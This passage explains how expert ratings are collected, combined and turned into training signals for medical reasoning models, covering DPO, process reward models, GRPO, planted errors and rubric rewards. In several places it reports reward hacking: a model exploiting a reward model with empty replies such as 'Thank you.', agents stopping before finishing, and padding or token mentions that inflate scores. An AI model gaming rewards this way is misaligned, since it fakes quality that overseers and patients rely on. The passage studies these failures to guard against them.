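Suppose individual scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, and every rater gives half a point too much to confident writing. The expected squared error of the average score is 1.25 with one rater and 0.33 with twelve, but it can't fall below 0.25 however many raters are added, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share. Agreement statistics don't reveal that bias either. If three radiologists all trust step 3 of the invented X-ray case without opening the earlier film, they will agree perfectly that a false statement is correct.

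Manglik and colleagues found a bias of this kind in language models used as judges. Two models from different companies ranked the reports of competing systems in much the same order, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. But when the researchers removed findings that an automated check had rated as unsupported by the cited traces, the judges preferred the unfiltered version in 13 of 16 direct comparisons, apparently because it contained more findings. Human experts may also favor longer reports, and a model in training can learn to exploit that preference.

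Experts can also disagree because they hold different professional standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. Even after a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists agreed little, with a single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.09 to 0.30 across eight questions. On whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits, they agreed less than would be expected by chance (alpha = −0.20).

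Interviews showed why the raters disagreed. One psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the first almost always gave it a 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which represents neither view. More raters would make the average more stable, but would not settle which standard a chatbot should meet.

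Low agreement isn't inevitable in mental health, however. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted chatbots' handling of suicide risk into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. A detailed form can settle some disputes before rating starts by adopting one standard, so the people who write the form need the authority to choose that standard.

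Missing information is easier to fix. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it suggests that it is worth giving every rater the full file, including any earlier film.

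### Combining the scores

A majority vote is quick, and it works well when each rater is usually right and their errors are independent. The *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.62 between individual radiologists and the majority. This figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because each radiologist's own vote counted toward the majority. Voting also discards the minority's reasons. If two radiologists trust step 3 and only the third opens the earlier film, the vote labels the false statement correct.

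In adjudication, another expert settles the split cases, ideally after reading each rater's reasons, so that the radiologist who opened the film can point out the nodule. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested its own reviewers by comparing each of three senior physicians with the shared judgement of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding whenever those two disagreed. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, an adjudicator would need to read a little under a quarter of the cases. But errors that all the raters share never reach the adjudicator, and the outcome can lean towards one person's view. In *JHealthBench-L*, the final labels matched one physician somewhat better than the other (F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.86).

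The third option is to keep every score. A step that two of three radiologists accept could then count as 0.67 in training, or a reward model could learn to predict the whole range of opinions. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this for evaluation because it separates a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from the disagreement. But keeping every score also keeps careless mistakes along with considered opinions, so a false statement such as step 3 still gets partial credit.

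Adjudication therefore suits factual questions that someone can check against the film, especially when a mistake could harm a patient. Majority voting costs less and can replace adjudication for minor points. Keeping the spread of ratings is better for questions on which competent radiologists may differ, such as how strongly to recommend a follow-up scan. A team that stores each rater's original score and reasons can choose a method for each question and change it later without asking the experts to rate everything again.

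## How ratings become changes in the model

A team can use expert ratings to train the model in three main ways. It can fine-tune the model on traces that experts approved, train it on pairs in which a rater preferred one trace to the other, or train a process reward model and use that model's scores in reinforcement learning. These methods need different kinds of feedback, so it helps to choose one before designing the rating form.

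### Fine-tuning on approved traces

The simplest route starts with a set of cases and, for each one, a trace and report that experts rated highly. Experts can also repair a trace. In the invented X-ray case, a radiologist could rewrite draft B's step 3 to say that the earlier film shows an 8 mm nodule partly behind a rib. The training program then goes through each approved text token by token and computes

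loss = −(sum of ln(probability that the model gave to each token))

Training on wording that experts approved adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss. Each token in that wording adds the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it, so a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 and a token at 0.8 adds only 0.22. Lowering the loss therefore makes the approved wording more likely.

The method trains the model to copy everything in the text, so the model learns an error the reviewers overlooked as readily as the sound steps around it. It learns nothing from traces that experts rejected. If it sees only a few corrected comparisons, it may also learn to mention an earlier nodule without getting better at finding one.

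The result depends heavily on how the team filters the traces. For one version of a medical model, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*FaithMed*, 2026) collected 15,900 traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 2,650 exam questions, and kept those with a correct final answer and a valid format. Draft B would pass that filter despite its false step 3. Jiang and colleagues' small model also learned by imitation. After training, it gave more correct answers, but more of its steps were wrong.

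### Direct preference optimisation

It is often easier for experts to say which of two traces is better than to write a good one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on such comparisons directly. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

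The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, here the two films and the request for a report.
- y_w is the text that the rater preferred, and y_l is the one that lost. Each includes the trace and the report.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
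- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose training has made the preferred trace about 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of 3, and the losing trace about a seventh as likely, a log-ratio of −2. The gap between the two log-ratios is 3 − (−2) = 5. With β at 0.1, the loss is −ln σ(0.1 × 5), or about 0.47. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

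| Log-ratio gap | σ(β × gap) | Loss | Weight of the pair in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The weighting in the last column explains much of how DPO behaves. A pair that the model still ranks in the wrong order changes the parameters a lot, while a pair that it already separates widely has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. A larger β makes the loss level off at a smaller gap. For example, a gap of 4 with β at 0.5 gives the same loss as a gap of 20 with β at 0.1.

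The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that a rater prefers one text to another with probability σ(difference in their rewards). Rafailov and colleagues showed that when a model is trained to maximise a reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference, that reward equals β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer needs no separate reward model. Their experiments covered summaries, dialogue and the tone of film reviews, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and did not involve expert ratings of reasoning.

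A preference between two drafts doesn't show which step decided it. If a radiologist prefers draft A to draft B, training pushes the model to raise the probability of every token in A and lower it for every token in B. Radiologists can sharpen the signal by pairing a faulty trace with their own correction of it. The text before the first change is the same in both traces and cancels in the formula, so training starts to separate them where the radiologist made that change.

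The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the preferred trace becomes less likely (a log-ratio of −1) and the losing trace much less likely (−6), the gap is again 5 and the loss again 0.47. A developer therefore needs to check whether the preferred traces have become less likely too.

Pairs also go out of date as the model changes, because they contain the mistakes of the earlier version that wrote them. In *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore have the updated model write new reports for each round of DPO. They rank the reports with automatic metrics because rankings from radiologists can be too expensive, so no expert judges the new pairs.

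### How XMedGPT got its training data

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, trained XMedGPT, a medical model whose tasks include chest X-ray reports, with fine-tuning and then DPO. They began with existing reports in which each sentence was linked to a region of the image. They gave GPT-4o the patient's complaint, the previous report and the finished reference report, and asked it to write out the reasoning from findings to impression in five steps, from naming the structures to examine to writing the final report. Experienced radiologists reviewed and validated the results, which produced 10,562 samples for fine-tuning. The radiologists therefore helped decide what reasoning the model would imitate, although GPT-4o had written it with access to the finished report.

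The 8,201 preference pairs came from computed scores, not from radiologists. XMedGPT generated several outputs for each case, and the researchers scored only the final report in each one, not the reasoning steps. They used CheXpert F1, which measures how well a report's findings match those in the reference report. The output with the higher score became the preferred one in the pair.

DPO still changed the reasoning, because both texts in each pair included it. If draft B's report happened to match the reference better than draft A's, DPO would make all of draft B more likely, including its false step 3.

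DPO raised CheXpert F1 on test cases from 0.362 to 0.372, a small gain on the same measure that had been used to select the pairs. Yang and colleagues also used Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation on which 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement, to measure how well the reasoning agreed with the final conclusions. Tau-b was 0.479 for consistency and 0.474 for completeness. These figures measure whether the reasoning fits the report, and a trace that misreads a film would still fit a report that repeats the misreading.

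### Training a process reward model

During training, a process reward model (PRM) receives the case and the trace up to the end of a step and predicts the label a rater gave that step. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the PRM assigned to the rater's label.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong step. A PRM for radiology reports would also need labels for steps after the first error, and it would need to take the images as input.

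### Group-relative advantages

The developer can then use the PRM's scores in reinforcement learning. DeepMedix-R1's developers trained it by comparing each draft's reward with the average for its group, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Earlier methods usually trained another large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing time.

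With outcome feedback, every token in a draft gets the same advantage. When the feedback is on the process instead, GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step. The table applies this to an invented group of only two drafts.

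| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Draft A, advantage | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Draft B, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Draft B, advantage | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.3 | +0.4 |

Draft B's false step gets the strongest push downwards. The two correct steps before it are also pushed down, because each step's score includes the ratings of the steps that follow. If step 1 reads the same in both drafts, the two pushes on it cancel. Step 2 gets a small net push downwards although it is correct. Larger groups of drafts reduce this kind of noise, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 drafts per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than older methods because a draft's value depends entirely on the other drafts in its group.

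Training keeps the updates small in two ways. It limits the credit it gives for changing a token's probability in a single round, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, much as β does in DPO.

In GRPO, a group in which every draft has the same reward provides no training signal, since all the advantages are zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Step scores can make some of these groups useful, because four drafts that all recommend the CT scan may still differ in how well they compare the films.

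The PRM's scores also become less reliable as the model changes, because the model starts to write traces unlike those the PRM learned from. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on new drafts mixed with 10% of older data. If radiologists provide the labels, they have to label another batch for each round of retraining.

### From step scores to one reward

Some training methods, and any choice between whole drafts, need a single number for each trace. The rule for combining a trace's scores into that number changes which behavior training rewards. In the table, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores.

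| Trace | Sum | Mean | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.146 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| The same steps plus six trivial ones at 0.99 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| Four steps at 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If step scores are averaged, a model can hide a bad step by adding padding. Six empty remarks raise the faulty trace's score to 0.88, almost as high as a sound trace's. If the scores are multiplied, ten good steps score about half as much as four, so a model gains by explaining less, even when the case needs a long explanation. Taking the minimum avoids the length problem, but the score then depends only on the worst step. Draft F, which wrongly says the patient is lying down, would rank as low as draft B if both errors had the same step score.

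None of these rules removes the need for a separate completeness score, since deleting the faulty step raises every figure except the sum.

When a PRM only chooses among finished drafts, the rule for combining its step scores often makes little difference to accuracy. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, choosing by the product gave the right answer on 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum did so on 77.6%. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum but adopted the minimum anyway, because one error invalidates a proof. That argument is weaker for reports, which can still be sound if they contain a harmless error. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers questions about images, found the geometric mean best or nearly best.

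Two rules for combining step scores can be about equally accurate yet choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) took groups of 32 mathematical solutions, deleted a reasoning step from one solution in each, and checked whether the top choice changed. Across 14 combinations of scoring model and test set, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often when step scores were combined by their product than by their geometric mean, though Zheng cautions that a changed choice isn't always a worse one. The two rules were also compared on unedited solutions scored by one of these models. On the easier test, each picked 447 correct answers out of 500, but they chose different solutions for 121 questions. On the harder test, they picked 372 and 369 correct answers and chose different solutions for 216 questions. Reviewers who have to read the reasoning would notice these differences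 even when the accuracy figures are the same.

The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the labels mean. Multiplying the scores works if each one is the probability that a step is correct, as with expert labels. Some developers instead label each step with an estimate of how often the model reaches the right answer from there. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that using only the last step's score works better with those labels, since each estimate already accounts for the steps that follow.

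In reinforcement learning, the rule for turning step scores into credit can decide whether training works. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained mathematics models using a PRM built from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had released. With the usual method, which credits a step with the sum of its own and later scores, general planning earned high scores and attempts at a solution often earned low ones, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at update 25, and the average score on five tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80.

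Cheng and colleagues then credited each step with the lowest score from that point on, and gave no credit to steps after the worst one. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. But around update 270, the model began to exploit the PRM itself by giving replies such as "Thank you.", which contain no false step. Supplying the correct answers for a tenth of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

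An earlier experiment got a different result. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) used a PRM to train a much smaller model. On easy problems, using the maximum step score worked best, while the mean and the minimum made the model worse. On harder problems, every version that used the PRM did worse than before training. The models were too small for this to settle which rule is best. But *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* found that the maximum performed poorly for choosing drafts. Together, the results suggest that a rule suited to choosing drafts may not suit training.

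A developer must also decide how much weight to give the steps relative to the outcome. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with a fixed weight on process reward. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, as agents kept gathering evidence but often stopped before delivering a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) instead multiplies a score for useful steps by a limited penalty for each kind of poor step, so extra length can't make up for poor quality and no single fault can reduce the whole reward to zero.

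### How FaithMed rewards single steps

FaithMed answers medical exam questions and can search medical texts while doing so. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians on an initial list of 26 yes-or-no criteria, based on five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the conclusion. A program tested the criteria on 300 traces. It merged criteria whose results were closely correlated, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of traces met. A medical expert then made final edits, which left 15 criteria, three for each stage.

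Removing one-sided criteria makes sense for training, because a criterion that every draft meets can't be used to rank them. But doing so could also remove a rule against a rare but dangerous error, because nearly every trace would meet that rule.

Clinicians shaped the criteria, but a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did the scoring during training. The reward for a step comes from the following calculation:

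1. The judge applies only the criteria that fit the step. The opening step faces the "ask" criteria, a search faces the "acquire" criteria, and the final answer faces the "assess" criteria. Any step that follows retrieved evidence also faces "appraise" and "apply".
2. The program groups the step with steps from other drafts that were in a similar position. All opening steps for a question form one group, and later steps share a group if they follow similar evidence.
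3. It subtracts the group's average from the score on each criterion. If two of eight opening steps identify the decisive symptoms, the average is 0.25, so those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. This stops easy criteria from dominating.
4. It combines the adjusted scores and normalises them within the group, which gives the step's process advantage.
5. It adds this to the advantage for the final answer:

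advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

Because the step scores have a small weight, the final answer has more influence on training. If a draft reaches the wrong answer and has an outcome advantage of −1, an excellent step with a process advantage of +2 still has a combined advantage of −0.9. But when all the drafts are right, or all are wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and the model can learn only from the step scores.

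Zhang and colleagues also tried giving every step the process score for the whole trace. That penalized early searches for later failures to appraise the evidence, and this version did worse overall than the one with separate step scores.

The wording of a criterion still matters, no matter how precisely the reward is assigned to a step. One "assess" criterion requires the model to name a tempting answer in its reasoning trace, identify the clue that weakens it and move to a better answer. A model could meet this criterion by mentioning a wrong diagnosis just so it can reject it.

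### Using ratings without rewarding the trace

When a team uses trace scores in DPO or reinforcement learning, training favors whatever reasoning raters or their stand-ins approve of, which may include reasoning that only looks sound. The team can also use its ratings in ways that put less optimization pressure on the trace, or none.

Fine-tuning on traces that experts rated highly pushes the model somewhat toward reasoning that raters like, since it learns to imitate those traces. But the traces are fixed before training starts, so training can't reward new ways of winning the raters' approval. This protection weakens if the team repeats the cycle many times, with the model writing new traces and the experts keeping the ones they like best.

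Ratings can also help choose among drafts without changing the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model (PRM) only for this. A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM chose one. This takes extra computation, since all the other drafts are discarded. More drafts also make it more likely that a bad one will get a high score. On the easiest problems, an outcome reward model chose slightly worse answers as the number of drafts grew, but the PRM did not.

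Finally, ratings can reveal problems in the training set. If radiologists keep giving failing ratings to the step that compares two films, the developer might find that few training cases include an earlier film, or that the reference reports rarely mention one. The reference text may also be wrong, as physicians found in MedPRMBench. The developer can fix the data and retrain the model without rewarding any trace. New expert ratings remain a fair test of the reasoning because the model was not trained to raise them.

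## Extending a small number of expert ratings

The radiologists who can judge a reasoning trace also read scans and sign reports, so scoring traces takes time away from patient care. Their time is therefore the main limit on how much feedback a model can get.

### What the ratings would cost

A simple formula gives the hours needed:

hours = traces × readings per trace × minutes per reading ÷ 60

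Suppose a hospital has 5,000 traces with eight steps each. Three radiologists score every trace, and a fourth settles disagreements on a quarter of them, roughly the rate of disagreement in HealthBench. Each trace therefore gets an average of 3.25 readings. Suppose also that a reading takes six minutes, since the radiologist has to open both films, and that a radiologist's time costs $150 an hour. All of these figures are assumptions.

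| Task | Readings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5,000 traces (40,000 steps) | 16,250 | 1,625 | $244,000 |
| Score 100,000 traces (800,000 steps) | 325,000 | 32,500 | $4.9 million |
| Score 64 drafts for each of 1,000 cases, with one radiologist per draft | 64,000 | 6,400 | $960,000 |

The 5,000 traces would take one radiologist about a year. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 step labels for mathematics, and the same number here would take a radiologist about 20 years. Reinforcement learning with 64 drafts per case would take a radiologist four years for a single pass through 1,000 cases, and the updated model would then write new drafts that nobody has scored. If a reading took three minutes instead of six, the step labels would still take about 10 years and the reinforcement learning two, which is impractical for most hospitals.

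Experts' time can yield more training feedback if they produce something reusable. They can describe typical errors for a program to insert, write criteria for a model to apply, give ratings for a model judge to imitate, or agree on rules that a program can check.

### Planted errors in clinical notes

Experts don't have to find planted errors, because the program that inserts them records where they are. MedPRMBench used planted errors in exam and case questions. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from the Mayo Clinic, used planted errors to train a PRM that checks notes written by AI scribes. Part of the motivation was cost, since a health system that compares several scribes may need tens or hundreds of clinicians to grade notes, and has to repeat the grading whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

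The PRM checks the "assessment and plan", the section that lists the patient's problems and what the doctor intends to do about each. Its steps are parts of the finished note, not of a separate reasoning trace, although this section contains much of the note's clinical reasoning. With advice from physicians, the researchers defined five kinds of step:

- the name of each medical problem
- each sentence under that problem
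- a completeness step after each problem
- a completeness step after the last problem, for the whole note
- an end-of-note step for overall quality.

The completeness steps add no text to the note. They give the PRM a place to record that something is missing, which MedPRMBench lacked.

The training data came from 1,272 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 had written a reference note for each one, in a format that a panel of internists recommended. A newer version, Gemini Pro 1.5, then generated a pool of mistakes for each note, and the team's physicians inspected them. These mistakes were of three types:

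- Factual inaccuracy: a detail from the conversation is wrong, such as a follow-up visit in six months instead of one.
- Hallucination: the note includes something that nobody mentioned, such as a new symptom.
- Unhelpfulness: a sentence is vague or confusing, or lacks an important detail.

A program swapped the mistakes into the reference notes. It also created a fourth type of error, incompleteness, by deleting sentences or whole problems. Each flawed note contained 4.8 errors on average, split almost evenly among the four types. The program also paraphrased some of the correct sentences so that the PRM would train on correct statements in varied wording. This produced 9,680 flawed samples in addition to the reference notes.

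Each step received a plus or a minus label. A wrong sentence got a minus, a deletion gave a minus to the matching completeness step, and any error gave a minus to the end-of-note step. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these labels. A step's score is the predicted probability that its label is a plus, and a note's score is the product of its step scores.

In one example, a patient has neck strain after a car accident. The flawed note leaves out the MRI scan that the doctor ordered, and the PRM scored the completeness step for that problem at 0.11. The note also tells the patient to return in a month instead of a week, and the PRM scored that sentence at 0.007.

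### Why 98.8% and 56.2% measure different things

Wang and colleagues tested the PRM in two ways, each on 80 conversations. In one test, it had to pick the error-free note from a set that also contained copies with planted errors. In the other, it had to pick which of three model-written notes physicians had preferred.

| | Picked the error-free note | Picked the physicians' favourite of three |
|---|---|---|
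| Trained PRM | 98.8% (79 of 80) | 56.2% (45 of 80) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge | 93.8% (75 of 80) | 50.0% (40 of 80) |

The error test is the easier one because the flawed copies contained the same kinds of mistake as the training data, usually several in each copy. A PRM with only a 50% chance of detecting each error would miss every error in a five-error note about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

The three notes in the preference test had no planted errors. They may have differed in length, emphasis or usefulness, and the PRM had learned little about which of these qualities physicians value. Wang and colleagues also collected preferences from obstetricians and emergency physicians, who often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it should address colleagues or patients. If internists differ among themselves too, even a perfect error detector would fall well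 short of 100% on this test.

The 56.2% is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers trained many versions of the PRM and reported the one that did best on this preference test. The test had only 80 cases, and the PRM's lead over Gemini was five cases. Random choice would score 33%, so the PRM did learn something about physicians' preferences, but it still missed their choice in 35 cases.

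Versions of the PRM that were better at finding the error-free note weren't reliably better at finding the preferred note. One version found the error-free note 97.5% of the time and the preferred note 43.8% of the time, while another scored 91.2% and 55.0%. The rule for combining step scores also mattered. Multiplying them gave the 56.2%, averaging gave 55.0%, taking the minimum gave 45.0%, and adding them up, which favors longer notes, gave 37.5%, barely better than chance.

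To find out which kind of accuracy matters more in use, the researchers ran a study with nine physicians. A model wrote 2,000 drafts of the note for each of 40 conversations, and each version of the PRM selected the draft it scored highest. At least three physicians then compared these notes without knowing which version had selected them, and the majority preference determined the result.

The physicians clearly preferred the notes chosen by a version that had done well on both tests (98.8% and 56.2%) to those chosen by a version that had done poorly on both (86.2% and 33.8%). When two versions had equal scores on one test, the one that did better on the other usually chose the better notes, and accuracy on preferences seemed to matter more. Both tests therefore help predict which PRM will choose well. The study compared versions of the PRM only with one another, so it doesn't show how much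 better the chosen notes were than an ordinary draft. The researchers also didn't use the PRM to train the model that writes the notes.

A hospital could use the same method for X-ray traces. A program could take a sound trace and replace "the earlier film shows an 8 mm nodule" with "the earlier film shows no nodule". Radiologists would need to check the sound traces and list the errors to insert, but they wouldn't have to score thousands of flawed copies. The PRM would learn most about the errors on their list, so they would still need to read some real traces to find errors the list leaves out.

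### Rubrics as rewards

An expert can write a rubric for each case, and a language model can then mark every draft against it. The reward is a weighted average:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

For the invented X-ray case, a radiologist might write four criteria, each marked 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if not.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft E | Draft F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
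| Reports growth from 8 mm to 14 mm | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes no false statement about the earlier film | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a CT scan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the nodule's position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.3** | **0.6** | **1.0** |

Draft B, with its false step 3, now scores below draft E, which never mentions the earlier film. A rubric can only penalize faults its author thought of, however. Draft F gets full marks although it wrongly says the patient is lying down, because no criterion covers the patient's position.

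If a rubric takes 20 minutes to write, rubrics for 1,000 cases would take about 333 hours and could be used on any number of drafts. A radiologist would need 6,400 hours per pass to read 64 drafts of each case. The ProfBench experts also agreed closely on specific criteria like these.

A single list of criteria shared by all cases takes even less work to write, and FaithMed used 15 criteria of this kind. But general criteria may not separate two good reports. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, using long research reports about law, business, science, health and other subjects. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, and three experts judged each pair. The researchers had already removed obviously weak reports, so the choices were hard. When a model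 scored the reports against general criteria written by people, the report the experts preferred scored higher only 48.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Lv and colleagues considered it impractical for experts to write a rubric for every question, so they trained a model to write the rubrics. The experts only had to say which of two reports was better. For each question, the model proposed several rubrics, and a judge model used each one to score both reports. A rubric earned +1 if the experts' preferred report scored higher and −1 if it didn't. The total reward also included a judge's rating of the rubric itself and a penalty for a faulty format.

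On pairs held back from training, the learned rubrics identified the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because the labels are majority votes of three experts.

The researchers then used the rubrics as a reward for training a report-writing system. Its score on a public test of research reports rose from 41.8 without this training to 49.3 with the learned rubrics, compared with 43.4 for GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 for the general ones. Experts helped create the reward, but language models did the scoring in both training and the test, and no experts judged the resulting reports. The gain may therefore partly reflect qualities that language models tend to score highly.

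### Teaching a model judge from experts' labels

A rubric reward is only as good as the model that applies it. One way to bring a judge closer to expert opinion is to train it on their ratings, but most collections of ratings contain a score without the reason for it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to fill in the missing reasons:

1. A reasoning model reads an item and the rating instructions, but not the human score. It reasons through the item and gives its own rating.
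2. It does this 16 times.
3. A program keeps the first attempt whose rating matches the human score and discards the rest.
4. The researchers train a smaller judge on the reasoning and scores that remain.

They tried this on eight rating tasks covering stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. On average, the rank correlation between the small judge and the human raters (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Training on the scores alone left it at 0.191, so the inferred reasoning seems to have produced the improvement. But the results were uneven, and for ratings of how engaging a story was, the correlation fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

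Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial judge, but they can change its instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used the inferred reasoning to rewrite the rating guide, adding a step-by-step procedure and a fuller description of each score. With the new guide, the average correlation between four commercial or large open models and the human raters rose from 0.316 to 0.361. The models also agreed more with one another.

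A model can match a rater's score without following the rater's reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model guessing at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human score at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The real model was not guessing, but some of the reasoning it kept will have reached the right score by luck. The researchers also made the task easier by removing from several datasets the items on which human raters disagreed strongly. The raters ranged from crowd workers to professional translators, and none of them rated medical or financial reports. Even after these improvements the correlations were modest, so a hospital that reused its radiologists' old scores in this way would still need to compare the judge with fresh expert ratings.

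### A judge that missed what clinicians saw

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of prompt in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 the patient's details and the doctors' chosen treatment for each of 200 fertility cases from a Chinese hospital, and had it write reasoning that led to that treatment. One prompt had no examples, another had five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and the third had six detailed examples that physicians had selected to cover the main treatments.

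Two senior fertility specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, independently scored all 600 traces from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4o scored the same traces against the same criteria.

| Prompt | Specialists: logic | Specialists: use of information | Specialists: clinical accuracy | GPT-4o: all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.96 to 4.00 |
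| Random examples | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 to 4.00 |
| Selected examples | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 | 3.98 to 4.00 |

The specialists rated the traces written with selected examples clearly higher on every criterion. GPT-4o, however, gave almost every trace a 4, and an overall test of its ratings showed no significant difference between the prompts on any criterion.

Some of the mistakes in the weaker traces were serious. In one case, both partners carried a harmful gene variant, so the clinic needed to test the embryos. This testing requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, because stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the test. In the traces written with no examples or with random examples, the model concluded that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal.

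A judge like this would also make a poor source of rewards. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every draft gets a 4. A stray 3 would be worse. If seven drafts get a 4 and one gets a 3, each of the seven has an advantage of about +0.4 and the other has about −2.6, so training would push hard against that draft because of one possibly arbitrary rating.

The study tested one judge with one prompt, and GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models, so a current judge might do better. Asking a judge to compare two traces might also reveal differences that a five-point scale hides. The specialists all came from one hospital and may share its habits. Liu and colleagues had shown the model the doctors' decision, so its reasoning explained that decision after the fact rather than working toward one.

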